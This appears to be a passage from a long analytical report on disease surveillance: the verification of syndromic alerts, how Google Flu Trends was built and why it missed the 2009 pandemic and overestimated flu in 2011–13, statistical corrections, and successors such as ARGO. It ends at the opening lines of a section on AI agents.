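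The share of alerts verified fell to 72% in 2016 before returning to 95% in 2017, when there were about three times as many alerts. Reporting may have improved that year, but verification may also have become more superficial as alerts increased. The system expanded from 98 health facilities to 1,982, and people who worked with it said the growth had slowed both verification and reporting. In 2016, staff verified only 21% of the most urgent alerts within the required 24 hours.

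The system raised many alerts for acute watery diarrhea in Al Baidha governorate several weeks before the authorities declared a cholera outbreak in the capital, Sana'a. Staff did not verify the alerts in time, and the alerts led to no further action.

### What a pooled figure hides

Zhang (2026), in *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, combined results from several countries and found a positive predictive value of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.66). Zhang concludes that about 64% of alerts are noise. The wide interval makes this a very rough estimate, and the systems differ so much that an average has little meaning. Individual values ranged from 0.06 to 0.95, and the $I^2$ statistic, which estimates the share of variation beyond chance, was 100%.

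Much of that variation comes from differing definitions, because the analysis combines different measures. The Yemeni figures, the highest in the analysis, are predictive values, which measure whether clinics had reported real cases. One of the lowest figures, 6.4% from reception centers for asylum seekers in Austria, appears in Zhang's list of studies as an alert rate. Another low value, from Ghana, seems to be the share of patients with flu-like illness who tested positive for influenza. Leaving out Yemen's 2017 figure alone lowers the pooled value to 0.26, and leaving out only the Austrian figure raises it to 0.43.

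Zhang also reports that the systems detected 91% of outbreaks, which looks hard to reconcile with the field trials. The figure depends on which studies are included. The review's 34 studies do not include the New York comparison with 49 stomach outbreaks or the four-state comparison with 124 clusters, neither of which found a match. One of the highest detection rates, 97%, comes from a Dutch committee that reads international reports about health threats, which is a sensible way to learn about an epidemic abroad but involves no count or baseline.

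A health department deciding how many staff to hire would do better with results from one similar system than with Zhang's average. It would also need to know what happened to the alerts that staff did not investigate, which studies rarely report.

### What the successes have in common

Some national systems have provided useful information before other sources did. England's program began in 1999 with a pilot in the West Midlands that counted calls to a health helpline about colds and flu. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that these calls rose before laboratory reports of influenza. Flu was expected, so the calls only had to indicate when it arrived. Zhang describes a larger lead in New York, where ambulance data indicated respiratory outbreaks about 18 days before public health investigators recognized them.

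Other English examples depended even more on what people already knew:

| Event | What people already knew | What the counts added |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at the Buncefield oil depot, 2005 | A huge smoke plume was drifting over southeast England | No sign of an effect on public health |
| Influenza pandemic, 2009 | A new flu virus was spreading | Very early activity in poorer districts of Birmingham |
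| Asthma in eastern England, 2021 | Apparently nothing | A sudden rise, which staff noticed on June 17 |

*Spike in Asthma Healthcare Presentations in Eastern England during June 2021* describes the case closest to what the inventors of syndromic surveillance had in mind. Staff saw an unexpected increase in the data and then investigated it. But it was a sharp rise in a specific complaint, which is the easiest kind to detect, and asthma does not spread from person to person.

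Staff at six American state and local health departments that had run syndromic surveillance for more than ten years gave a similar account in interviews. Three departments could give an example of it detecting something before traditional systems did: a cluster of foodborne illness in one and a surge of flu in the other two. All six said it was not routinely useful or efficient for early outbreak detection. Six departments chosen for convenience cannot represent the whole country, but their staff were well placed to know the system's strengths.

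*The Development and Growth of the English National Real-Time Syndromic Surveillance Program* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with the English team and its early supporters, many of whom stressed that the service has several purposes. Staff can use the same data to track flu, heat waves and the effects of a fire, so a poor result for one disease doesn't mean the whole service is failing. The interviewees concede that it adds little for small local stomach outbreaks, and say they concentrate on general rises that suggest norovirus.

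This is a reasonable argument, and the low cost of reusing existing records strengthens it. The risk is that a service with enough purposes can always point to one that is going well, so each purpose needs its own test. Flu surveillance can be tested by how many days earlier the counts show a rise than laboratory reports do. The test for reassurance is how large an incident could go unnoticed in the data. The Olympic team estimated this before the Games by working through scenarios, so it had some idea of what a day of normal data could rule out.

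## Google Flu Trends: how it was built and why it missed the 2009 pandemic

Google Flu Trends had a single purpose, so it was easier to test than England's surveillance service. Google launched it in November 2008 as a free website that estimated ILI in the United States from Google searches. CDC took one to two weeks to publish its own figures, while Google could update its estimates daily. Five months after the launch, a new influenza virus reached the country, and the estimates hardly changed.

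### From 50 million queries to 45

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) built the model starting from the 50 million most common search queries in the United States, on any subject. Each exact wording was a separate query, so "flu indications" and "indications of the flu" counted as two. For every query they calculated a weekly query fraction, the number of searches for it in a region divided by all searches there. Dividing by all searches kept growth in Google use from looking like an epidemic.

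The reference data were CDC's weekly ILI percentages for nine regions. Ginsberg and colleagues used 128 weeks from September 2003 to March 2007, or 1,152 data points. CDC published no figures for weeks outside flu season, so the fit included no summer data.

This equation links searches to illness:

$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{where} \quad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

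$P$ is the share of doctor visits for ILI, $Q$ is the share of searches related to ILI, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Fitting the line to past data gives the intercept $\beta_0$ and the slope $\beta_1$. The logit, or log-odds, keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. If $\beta_1$ is 1 and a small $Q$ doubles, an estimate of 2% rises to just under 4%.

Choosing which searches to include in $Q$ was harder, and Ginsberg and colleagues automated it. For each of the 50 million queries, their procedure fitted the equation with that query alone as $Q$, using three quarters of the weeks in one region, and measured how well the result correlated with CDC's figures for the remaining quarter. It did this in each of the nine regions, leaving out each quarter in turn, and ranked the queries by the average of each query's 36 correlations. Ginsberg and colleagues then added up the query fractions of the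 top-ranked queries, trying different cutoffs. The sum of the first 45 matched the left-out weeks best.

The finished model had an average correlation of 0.90 with CDC's figures in the weeks used to build it. The average was 0.97 in 42 later weeks that were not used to choose the queries or fit the model. On March 3, 2008, for example, the model indicated that flu had already peaked in the Mid-Atlantic states, and CDC's data later confirmed this. The later weeks were a proper test, but they covered little more than one ordinary flu season.

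### Why basketball matched the flu

All of the top 45 queries were related to flu, but 19 of the next 55 were not, and those 19 made up more than half of that group's search volume. Some were about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter. The 81st query was "oscar nominations," and adding it made the fit much worse. Ginsberg and colleagues report that they chose the cutoff at 45 because it gave the best fit, and that this cutoff excluded the basketball queries. Some later accounts say instead that the engineers removed those queries by hand.

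An invented example shows how closely an unrelated query can match flu:

| | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILI, % of visits | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Basketball searches per 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The two rows have a correlation of 0.96, as high as Google's model achieved in its best region during the fitting period. If a new virus raised ILI to 4% in May, basketball searches would stay at their usual May level, and an estimate based on them would stay at about 1%.

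Seasonal searches are a much bigger problem than random coincidence. Among 50 million series of pure noise, the best match with 128 weeks of data from one region would have a correlation of about 0.46, far below what the model achieved. But many search topics become popular every autumn and fade every spring, and among 50 million queries, some will peak in almost exactly the same weeks as flu. The 1,152 data points do little to rule these out, because neighboring weeks and neighboring regions tend to have similar amounts of flu. The data effectively cover only four winters, and any query that happened to fit those four would rank high.

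Ginsberg and colleagues' ranking was a partial safeguard because it favored queries that followed regional differences in ILI over topics that were popular everywhere at the same time. Even so, 19 unrelated queries made the top 100. Leaving out a quarter of the weeks could not solve the problem either, because those weeks also came from flu seasons.

The 45 chosen queries were all about illness, but many of them could track winter rather than flu. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that only 2% of their search volume came from queries containing the word "flu." Far more came from searches about pneumonia, bronchitis, strep throat and antibiotics. Strep throat is a bacterial infection, and antibiotics do not work against flu. People search for these topics more in winter, when flu is also common, but they might not during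 a flu epidemic in May.

Health departments noticed a related weakness before the pandemic. *Searching for better flu surveillance?*, by Olson, Baer and colleagues, compared Google's estimates with emergency and outpatient visits in five states and three cities. They sent Google a draft in January 2009. Both sources correlated almost perfectly with CDC's figures over a whole season, but the visits matched better in the first half, when early warning matters most. Google replied that the comparison depended too much on Thanksgiving week, when people search differently. The health departments removed that week, and Google's estimates still lagged over the next eight weeks. The departments suspected that Google had fitted its model too closely to weeks without flu and weeks at the peak, and not closely enough to the rise in between.

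### The first wave

On April 29, 2009, Google's *Experimental Flu Trends for Mexico* (2009) reported that flu-related searches had been rising in Mexico City and a few other Mexican states since the week of April 19. The engineers had tried to filter out searches prompted by news rather than illness. They described the U.S. estimates as "still generally low," as they expected with so few confirmed cases. The technology publication eWeek noted that the estimates were low even in California and Texas, where the new strain had appeared.

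A low estimate was reasonable while few Americans were known to be infected, but the estimates stayed low as the virus spread. Cook and colleagues, a team from Google and CDC, later compared the original model with CDC's ILI data:

| Period | Correlation | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 to March 2009 | 0.91 | 0.6 |
| First wave, March to August 2009 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
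| Second wave, August to December 2009 | 0.92 | 2.3 |

The correlation recovered in the second wave, but the error almost tripled. Correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, and it can be high even if one is far below the other. The original model's estimates peaked in the same week as CDC's data but were much too low. Cook and colleagues write that the model performed well in this wave, which is true of its timing but not of the size of its estimates.

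Cook and colleagues also exclude the weeks of April 27 and May 3 from their figures for the first wave, because of "tremendous media attention." Excluding them makes sense for studying how sick people search, since many healthy people were probably searching too, but a health official using the website in those weeks could not leave them out.

The model failed largely because searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia, and their symptoms made up 48% of its search volume, while searches about the symptoms of flu itself made up only 8%. The model added all its queries together, so each influenced the estimate in proportion to its volume. If searches for flu symptoms double and everything else stays the same, $Q$ rises by only 8%, and with $\beta_1$ at 1, an estimate of 2% becomes about 2.2%. If searches about complications fall by a sixth at the same time, the estimate doesn't rise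 at all.

Searches for flu complications were lower throughout the pandemic than the amount of ILI would have predicted. When Cook and colleagues tested some queries one at a time, estimates based only on "symptoms of flu" continued to follow CDC's data closely, while those based on "symptoms of bronchitis" or "symptoms of pneumonia" were too low. The original model therefore contained at least one query that still worked, but its volume was too small to make up for the rest. "Swine flu" was not in the model, because it had not tracked flu in earlier seasons.

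Cook and colleagues cannot say exactly why people searched differently. Flu patients may use other words in spring than in winter, or they may have had less reason to look up pneumonia. The CDC data may also have changed, because some evidence suggests that people with mild illness were more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic. That would make ILI visits rise more than illness did, so part of the model's apparent error may come from the reference data.

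Ginsberg and colleagues had considered that in a pandemic, patients might use the same queries as before, or worried healthy people might search too and make the estimates too high. They did not mention that searches might fall short. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, describes "spike detectors" that guarded against panic by removing sudden surges in flu searches, because surges caused by news usually last three to seven days. A fast outbreak can also cause a sudden surge, so such a filter could remove searches caused by real illness, although Cook and colleagues do not list it among the causes of the 2009 error.

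### New York's emergency rooms against Google's estimates

The most detailed independent evaluation came from New York City's health department and two research institutions. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with health data for the whole country, the Mid-Atlantic states (New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania) and New York City over ten flu seasons, from June 2003 to March 2013. The national and regional data came from CDC, and the city's came from its emergency department system, which by then covered more than 95% of emergency visits.

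They measured the size of each epidemic by adding up, week by week, the percentage points by which ILI exceeded a Serfling baseline. They did the same with Google's estimates. These are the results for spring 2009:

| | Excess in health data | Excess in original Google model | Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.3 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 27.2 | 0.6 | 2% |
| New York City | 55.5 | 1.3 | 2% |

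In New York City's worst week, 14.3% of emergency visits were for influenza-like illness (ILI), while the highest Google estimate that spring was 1.4%. Google's national and Mid-Atlantic estimates never stayed above the epidemic threshold for two consecutive weeks. Its New York estimates did, but three weeks later than the city's emergency visits. Worried people who did not have flu probably added to those visits, as they had during the anthrax attacks. But Google's estimate would be about right only if they accounted for nearly all of the excess visits.

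Copeland and colleagues, writing for Google, describe the model as "slightly underestimating" the pandemic. Nationally, its largest error in percentage points was small, because ILI peaked at only 2.7% of visits that spring. The miss is still serious, because a surveillance system has to distinguish an epidemic from an ordinary May, and the national estimates did not.

Olson and colleagues also calculated R-squared, the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with the other explains. For New York it fell from 0.89 in the fitting period to 0.03 between March 2007 and August 2009, a period the model had not been fitted to. This drop needs context because the comparison is between Google's estimates for New York State and visits in the city, and because the later period mixes ordinary seasons with the pandemic. In the spring wave alone, R-squared was 0.78, so the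 two series still moved together, but when ILI's share of city visits rose by ten percentage points, Google's estimate rose by only about half a point. The line that fits the pandemic is much flatter than the one that fits the ordinary seasons, so no single line fits both.

The national results seem to contradict Google's own evaluation. For the spring wave, Olson and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.91, or a correlation of about 0.95, while Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29. The results probably differ because Olson and colleagues include the week ending May 2, when national ILI peaked, and Cook and colleagues leave it out. In a short series, one extreme week can largely determine the correlation. The finding that the model registered 3% of the excess is more useful because it shows directly how much of the wave the estimates missed.

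### The September rebuild

Google replaced the model on September 24, 2009. Cook and colleagues call this a planned annual update, whereas Copeland and colleagues describe it as a response to the pandemic and say that Google did not update the model every year. The engineers used much the same method as before but allowed less common queries. They ended up with about 160 queries, compared with about 40 by Cook and colleagues' count of the original model, and the content changed greatly:

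| Subject of the searches | Original model | Rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|
| Flu complications and their symptoms | 48% | 17% |
| Flu symptoms | 8% | 69% |
| Related diseases, such as strep throat | 16% | under 1% |
| Antibiotics | 12% | 0% |
| Cold and flu remedies | 12% | 4% |
| Names for flu | under 1% | 3% |

The new queries were an improvement because they were much more directly about flu. They were also less common than the queries they replaced, so the total search volume behind the estimates fell to a quarter of what it had been.

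The rebuilt model had a correlation of 0.95 with CDC's data in the first wave, compared with 0.29 for the original. But the engineers had chosen the queries and fitted the model using data up to September 13, 2009, which included the entire first wave. Queries that had risen in the spring, even by coincidence, were more likely to be chosen, so a good match with the spring data didn't show that the model would work for another new virus. Google couldn't test whether it would, because the only new virus in the records was now part of the training data.

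Google also replaced the old estimates on its website with retrospective estimates from the rebuilt model. The national chart then followed the spring wave closely, although those estimates had not been available that spring.

Even with the first wave in its training data, the rebuilt model reproduced only 71% of the excess in the Mid-Atlantic region and 28% in New York City, compared with 94% nationally. The engineers had fitted it to CDC's data, which a model can match while missing much of the epidemic in one badly affected city.

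The autumn wave was the rebuilt model's first real test, although the training data included about six weeks of what Cook and colleagues count as the second wave. Olson and colleagues found that the national estimates followed ILI very closely, with an R-squared of 0.98, and registered 74% of the excess. In New York City, the estimates captured 92% of the excess but peaked three weeks too early. These results were much better than the original model's in the spring, but the task was also easier because the virus was the same and the engineers already had more than five months of data on how Americans searched as it spread. The rebuilt model made its largest error three years later, when it overestimated flu in an ordinary season.

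## Google Flu Trends: why it overestimated flu from 2011 to 2013

The model that Google rebuilt in September 2009 followed CDC's figures closely for about two years. According to *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), its estimates then exceeded CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 21, 2011, to September 1, 2013. The error was easy to overlook at first because there was little flu in the winter of 2011–12. In the first week of January 2012, Google estimated that ILI accounted for 2.86% of doctor visits, while CDC reported 1.74%. Google's estimate was almost two thirds too high, but the gap was only about one percentage point. A year later, in a moderately severe season, the gap reached six points.

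### A season two to three times too large

Olson and colleagues compared Google's estimates for 2012–13 with the same three sets of health data they had used for the pandemic:

| | United States | Mid-Atlantic states | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly ILI, health data | 6.1% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Highest weekly ILI, Google | 10.6% | 13.0% | 12.7% |
| Google's excess illness, as a multiple of the health data's | 2.68 | 2.08 | 2.96 |
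| Start of the epidemic in Google's estimates | 8 weeks early | 9 weeks early | 11 weeks early |
| Peak in Google's estimates | 3 weeks late | 3 weeks late | Same week |
| R-squared | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Slope | 1.91 | 2.29 | 2.63 |

Judged by R-squared alone, the model appeared to work. R-squared was highest in New York City, where Google overstated the epidemic the most. As in the spring of 2009, the error of scale shows only in the slope. Nationally, Google's estimate rose by 1.91 percentage points for each one-point rise in ILI.

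Overestimating flu can also make the season appear to start too early. Olson and colleagues dated the start of the epidemic from the first of several consecutive weeks above a threshold, which they derived for each series from its own past. If a series suddenly runs at twice its old level, it crosses that threshold long before flu arrives. Google's national estimates crossed their threshold in late September, while CDC's figures did not cross theirs until the second half of November, so a health official relying on Google would have announced the flu season two months early.

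Google's estimate peaked three weeks after CDC's, partly because CDC reports ILI as a percentage of doctor visits. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, point out that people make fewer doctor visits at Christmas, which raises the percentage due to ILI. CDC's percentage peaked in Christmas week, but the number of ILI visits peaked two weeks later, only one week before Google's estimate.

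The error was visible at the time. On January 26, 2013, Keith Winstein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology plotted the two public series on a chart titled *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* and marked a gap of 6.3 percentage points for the week ending January 19. Google replaced the model nine months later.

### Did the news make healthy people search?

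Google's engineers blamed news coverage for the overestimates. In a post quoted in eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, the Google engineer Christian Stefansen wrote that Americans had made more flu-related searches in early 2013 than ever before. If coverage of a bad season led healthy people to look up flu, the model would have counted their searches as signs of illness. Google's filter for sudden surges would not have helped because, as Copeland and colleagues explain, it did not correct for search volume that stayed high all season.

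News can drive searches. Wilson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Social media*, describe research on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when searches and tweets containing the word "Ebola" peaked within 24 hours of events such as the first case in a new country. They conclude that illnesses with less news value are easier to track online. *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* likewise found that searches closely followed news coverage. Neither result shows how much of Google's error in 2013 came from the news.

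Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause. They argue that the estimates were already far too high in 2011–12, before the heavy coverage, and that the model had handled earlier scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. They also criticize Google's evidence, a chart comparing news volume with the model's errors. The chart is labeled 2004 to 2013, but its news data seem to begin in 2010, after both scares. Google did not say where the news data came from.

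The argument from 2011–12 is strong, but the argument from the earlier scares is much weaker, because the rebuilt model's training data included both the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu. Google would therefore have been less likely to select queries that rose with news coverage but not with illness. Lazer and colleagues also judge that coverage was unlikely to have been greater in 2013 than in 2009, which is reasonable but still a guess, because they had no measure of how the two compared.

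In their figures for the week starting January 6, 2013, Google estimated 10.11% against CDC's 4.33%, an error of 133%. That is twice the proportional error of a year earlier. News coverage could explain much of the increase, but it does not easily explain the error already present in 2012.

### Changes to the search engine

Lazer's team thought Google's changes to its search engine were a more likely cause. Changes meant to make searching quicker and more useful also affect what people search for. In June 2011, Google announced that it had begun suggesting additional searches alongside its results. In February 2012, it announced that people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough would see possible diagnoses.

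Such a change could raise the estimates even if the number of people with flu stayed the same. Suppose that 100 people with flu search for "flu symptoms" each day. Google then begins to suggest "flu treatment" to them, and 40 of them click on it. If both queries are in the model, it now counts 140 searches from the same 100 people, and with a slope of 1 the estimate rises by about 40%. The error lasts as long as Google keeps showing the suggestion.

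This is a form of drift, a gradual or sudden change in what a count measures. It is hard to avoid because the people who improve a search engine have no reason to consult those who use its records to track disease. Google's official search blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012.

The dates and nature of the two changes are documented, but their effect on the model is an inference. Google never published the list of queries, so outsiders could not check whether it included the suggested searches. Lazer's team used Google Correlate, a public tool for finding searches that matched a given curve, and found that searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu rose and fell with the model's errors. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit the media explanation, since healthy people worried about flu might well look up treatments. Selecting searches because they match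 a curve can also turn up unrelated ones, as it did when Google found searches about high school basketball.

The timing supports part of their case, since the long run of overestimates began two months after Google announced the suggested searches. The diagnoses came too late to explain the large error of January 2012, though they could have contributed to the next winter's. A convincing test would have compared users who saw the suggestions with users who did not, and only Google could have run it.

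### Manipulation by the people being counted

Lazer's team distinguished the provider's own changes ("blue team" dynamics) from deliberate distortion of the data by the people being observed ("red team" dynamics). Political campaigns and companies, for example, know that journalists follow what is popular on Twitter and have used various tricks to make a candidate or product trend. Unlike a provider, whose changes distort the count as a side effect, a manipulator intends to distort the count and can adapt when somebody corrects it. As the data become more useful, people have more reason to manipulate them.

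Lazer's team saw no sign that anyone had manipulated Google Flu Trends, but an accident showed that it would have been possible. When the service launched in 2008, *The New York Times* printed a query that the model used, and Copeland and colleagues report that searches for it increased immediately. The readers were presumably just curious, but Google concluded that it had to keep the other queries secret.

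Google's secrecy made the estimates harder to manipulate but also harder to check. Lazer and colleagues found that a file on Google's website, which was supposed to contain the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years, did not match the numbers on the main page. They tried to ask Google about it, but the feedback form led to a notice that nobody could reply. They eventually used an archived copy of the site to establish that the file held results from the original 2008 model.

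### A model fitted to other seasons

By January 2013, the model was more than three years old, and its training data ended in September 2009. Copeland and colleagues tested whether age was the problem by retraining it on data from 2003 to 2012. They also tried an elastic net, a regression that gives each query its own weight but penalizes large weights, so that most queries count for little or nothing. These are their estimates for the worst weeks, as percentages of doctor visits:

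| Week starting | CDC | Model in use | Same model, retrained | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 5.26 |
| December 30, 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 5.15 |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 6.20 |
| January 13, 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 5.82 |
| January 20, 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 5.39 |

In the week starting January 13, retraining removed 2.35 of the 6.04 points of error, or 39%. Old training data were part of the problem, but the retrained model would still have been badly wrong. The elastic net did much better, probably because a surge in one popular query could no longer move the estimate as much. But the engineers made this comparison after the season, when they knew the right answer.

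Google had built both models using data that included the 2003–04 epidemic, which Olson and colleagues call roughly comparable in intensity to the 2012–13 season. But the way people searched had changed between 2003 and 2013, and retraining could not fully correct for that because most of the added data came from before the change.

All of these factors probably contributed. I think drift contributed most, because random flaws in an old model should make some estimates too low, and 100 of the 108 estimates were too high. It is much less certain whether the drift came from Google's changes or from users' habits.

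### How to correct the estimates without knowing the cause

The errors were regular enough that Google could have corrected them without determining their cause. If an estimate was too high one week, it was usually too high the next week as well, and the size of the error varied with the time of year. Although CDC's figures arrived late, they showed how far off Google's recent estimates had been.

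Lazer and colleagues combined the sources in this equation:

$$F_t = \alpha + \beta_1 G_t + \beta_2 F_{t-2} + \beta_3 (G_{t-2} - F_{t-2}) + \beta_4 (G_{t-3} - F_{t-3}) + \gamma_{w(t)}$$

The equation predicts $F_t$, CDC's figure for week $t$, and $G_t$ is Google's estimate for the same week. $F_{t-2}$ is CDC's figure from two weeks earlier, the latest one assumed to be available. The two terms in parentheses are Google's errors from two and three weeks earlier, since the previous week's error is not yet known. The last term, $\gamma_{w(t)}$, adjusts for the week of the year.

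Here is one week's correction with invented numbers:

| | Three weeks ago | Two weeks ago | This week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's estimate | 3.8% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| CDC's figure | 2.6% | 3.0% | Not yet known |
| Google's error | 1.2 | 1.5 | Not yet known |

Suppose that fitting the equation to past data gave $\alpha$ = 0, $\beta_1$ = 0.7, $\beta_2$ = 0.3, $\beta_3$ = −0.5 and $\beta_4$ = −0.2, with a seasonal adjustment of 0.1. The corrected estimate is then

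$$0.7(6.0) + 0.3(3.0) - 0.5(1.5) - 0.2(1.2) + 0.1 = 4.21$$

or about 4.2%, compared with Google's 6.0% and CDC's two-week-old 3.0%. The searches contribute the news that flu is rising, and the CDC data bring the estimate down to a believable level. With these weights, an overestimate that stayed the same every week would cancel out completely. A new error would not. If a scare added two points to Google's estimate this week, the corrected figure would rise by 1.4, and the equation would not begin to compensate until two weeks later.

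Lazer's team measured the benefit by the mean absolute error, which is the average gap from CDC's figure in percentage points, whether high or low. The first column below comes from an analysis they published in March 2014, and the second from their evaluation of the model that Google introduced in the autumn of 2013:

| Estimate based on | 2009 model | 2013 model, first 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Google alone | 0.486 | 0.211 |
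| Earlier CDC data and the season | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Both, with Google's recent errors | 0.232 | 0.085 |

Projecting forward from old CDC data would have been considerably more accurate than using Google's 2009 model alone. Combining the model's estimates with CDC data was more accurate still, with an error 25% smaller than that of a projection based on CDC data and the season. The searches contained useful information that Google was not fully using in its own estimates.

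Martin and colleagues found an even simpler correction, which needs only one parameter. They took CDC's preliminary figure for the previous week and changed it by 0.65 times the percentage change in Google's estimate:

$$\hat{F}_t = F_{t-1}\left(1 + 0.65\,\frac{G_t - G_{t-1}}{G_{t-1}}\right)$$

If Google's estimate is double the true level in both weeks, the factor of two cancels. For October 2010 to July 2013, this correction reduced the sum of squared errors from 177.4 to 12.1 and put the 2012–13 peak at 5.9%, close to CDC's 6.1%. Fitting it only to data from before that season gave 0.66 instead of 0.65, so the correction could have been made before the worst errors occurred.

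Most of the improvement came from CDC's data. Repeating the previous week's CDC figure gave a sum of 17.0, which accounts for 97% of the reduction from 177.4 to 12.1. Martin and colleagues describe the parameter as stable, but they got a value of 1.1 when they fitted it to 2013–14 alone, after Google had changed its model, so the correction also needs checking.

### The 2013–14 season and the end of publication

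Google's new model did better in 2013–14 but still overestimated flu in 23 of the 31 weeks that Lazer and colleagues examined. They put its peak about 30% above CDC's, while Martin and colleagues put it only 9.1% above. The two teams may have compared the peaks differently. Google's peak came a week after CDC's, so comparing the same week would give a larger gap. Google's average error was now slightly smaller than that of a projection from CDC data and the season, but with 30 weeks of data the difference could easily have been due to chance. The combined estimate had by far the smallest error, and its advantage across ten regions was statistically significant.

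It is unclear what Google had changed. Copeland and colleagues announced an elastic net and a way to reduce the effect of searches prompted by news coverage. Lazer and colleagues assumed that the new model had both, and worried that it might now miss real illness in a season with heavy coverage. But a year after the announcement, Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, described the same model as retrained but "still using the original method."

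Stefansen also confirmed that until then the service had used CDC's data only for training and never during a season. For the 2014–15 season, Google introduced a model that used CDC's figures as they were released, much as its critics had recommended. The public estimates ended after that season. In August 2015, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that the company would stop maintaining the website and send its search data to Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and CDC's influenza division. Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy.

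### ARGO and other successors

Researchers outside Google had already begun to build models that are regularly updated with new data. Santillana (2014) describes one that selects its own search queries and updates every week as the CDC publishes new figures. The best known successor is ARGO ("autoregression with Google search data"). *Autoregression* means predicting a series partly from its own past values. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* presents it as a remedy for the weaknesses of Google's static approach.

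ARGO refits its weights on a moving window of the last two years of data. If Google starts suggesting a query to more people, the query's relationship with flu changes, and ARGO gradually adjusts the query's weight. According to a summary republished by The Living Library, the researchers also excluded winter searches such as those about the Oscars, and ARGO clearly outperformed Google's estimates from March 2009 to July 2015. However, two years after a pandemic, the window no longer contains any data from it.

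Google researchers returned to the problem in *Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024). They used a language model to turn searches into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then combined these into one short summary of everything people searched for. Differently worded searches about the same symptom get similar numbers, so the method doesn't require picking 45 or 160 exact phrases. The researchers reported that flu estimates based on this summary were at least as good as those from more complex methods. Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot* notes that the estimates use search data alone. They could therefore still be vulnerable to drift. The article reports no plan to bring the public service back.

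### Search-based estimates in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies suggest that searches are still good at showing when illness rises and falls, but not how much of it there is. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* compared English searches in the winter of 2023–24 with a study that tracked symptoms in the general population. Google Trends, which publishes the relative popularity of searches, matched the timing and number of the peaks and how fast symptoms increased, but it was on a different scale and so could not show how many people were ill. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, a recent overview of methods, states that Google Trends measures public interest rather than disease.

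How much search data improve estimates depends on how late the official data are. *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* found that a model using only searches had the lowest error in most Brazilian states, lower even than a model that combined searches with reported cases. This is the opposite of the American result for flu. Brazilian dengue reports are so delayed that using the latest count as the current estimate seriously underestimates cases. Adding those reports to a model may therefore do little to improve it.

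American data on hospital admissions for flu, by contrast, now come out weekly with a delay of only one week. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) notes this short delay, which gives search data less of a head start than in 2008. For COVID-19, *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) reports that search data improved forecasts only marginally while admissions were rising and made them worse at the peak and afterward. The researchers dropped search data from their final model, partly because Google offered no official way for software to retrieve the data and the unofficial tools were slow.

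Google published live estimates of American flu for several years and let others check them, and none of these studies repeats that.

### AI answers and chatbots

Google has since changed its search engine far more than it did in 2011. *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* cites research in which AI answered 1% of COVID-related searches in 2024 and more than 66% in 2025. Some people also use AI chatbots instead of a search engine. In a 2024 survey cited in *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms*, 17% of adults said they used chatbots at least once a month to find health information.

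A person who asks a chatbot about a fever does not appear in Google's search data. Someone who gets an AI answer at the top of Google's results has made one search that counts, but may not make the two or three follow-up searches that were once typical. Both effects would lower the count for a given amount of illness, whereas the search suggestions of 2011 probably raised it. People are also typing longer queries, and Tubefilter reports that those of six to nine words are growing fastest. This would spread searches across many more wordings and make a model that counts exact phrases less accurate.

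No study cited here has measured these predictions about flu searches. People see many more AI answers than before, but it is not known whether a given number of flu patients now makes fewer searches. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) explains that this is hard to establish because most studies cannot separate changes in what Google displays from changes in what people ask. A model like ARGO would adjust to a slow decline in searching. Adjusting to a feature that spreads from 1% to 66% of searches within about a year would be harder, especially if much of the change comes in summer, when there is too little flu to show that the old weights are wrong.

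## How behavior spreads among AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, for example by running code, editing files and sending messages. Chatbots mostly just answer questions. Companies often run thousands of copies of the same model at once, each with its own task.

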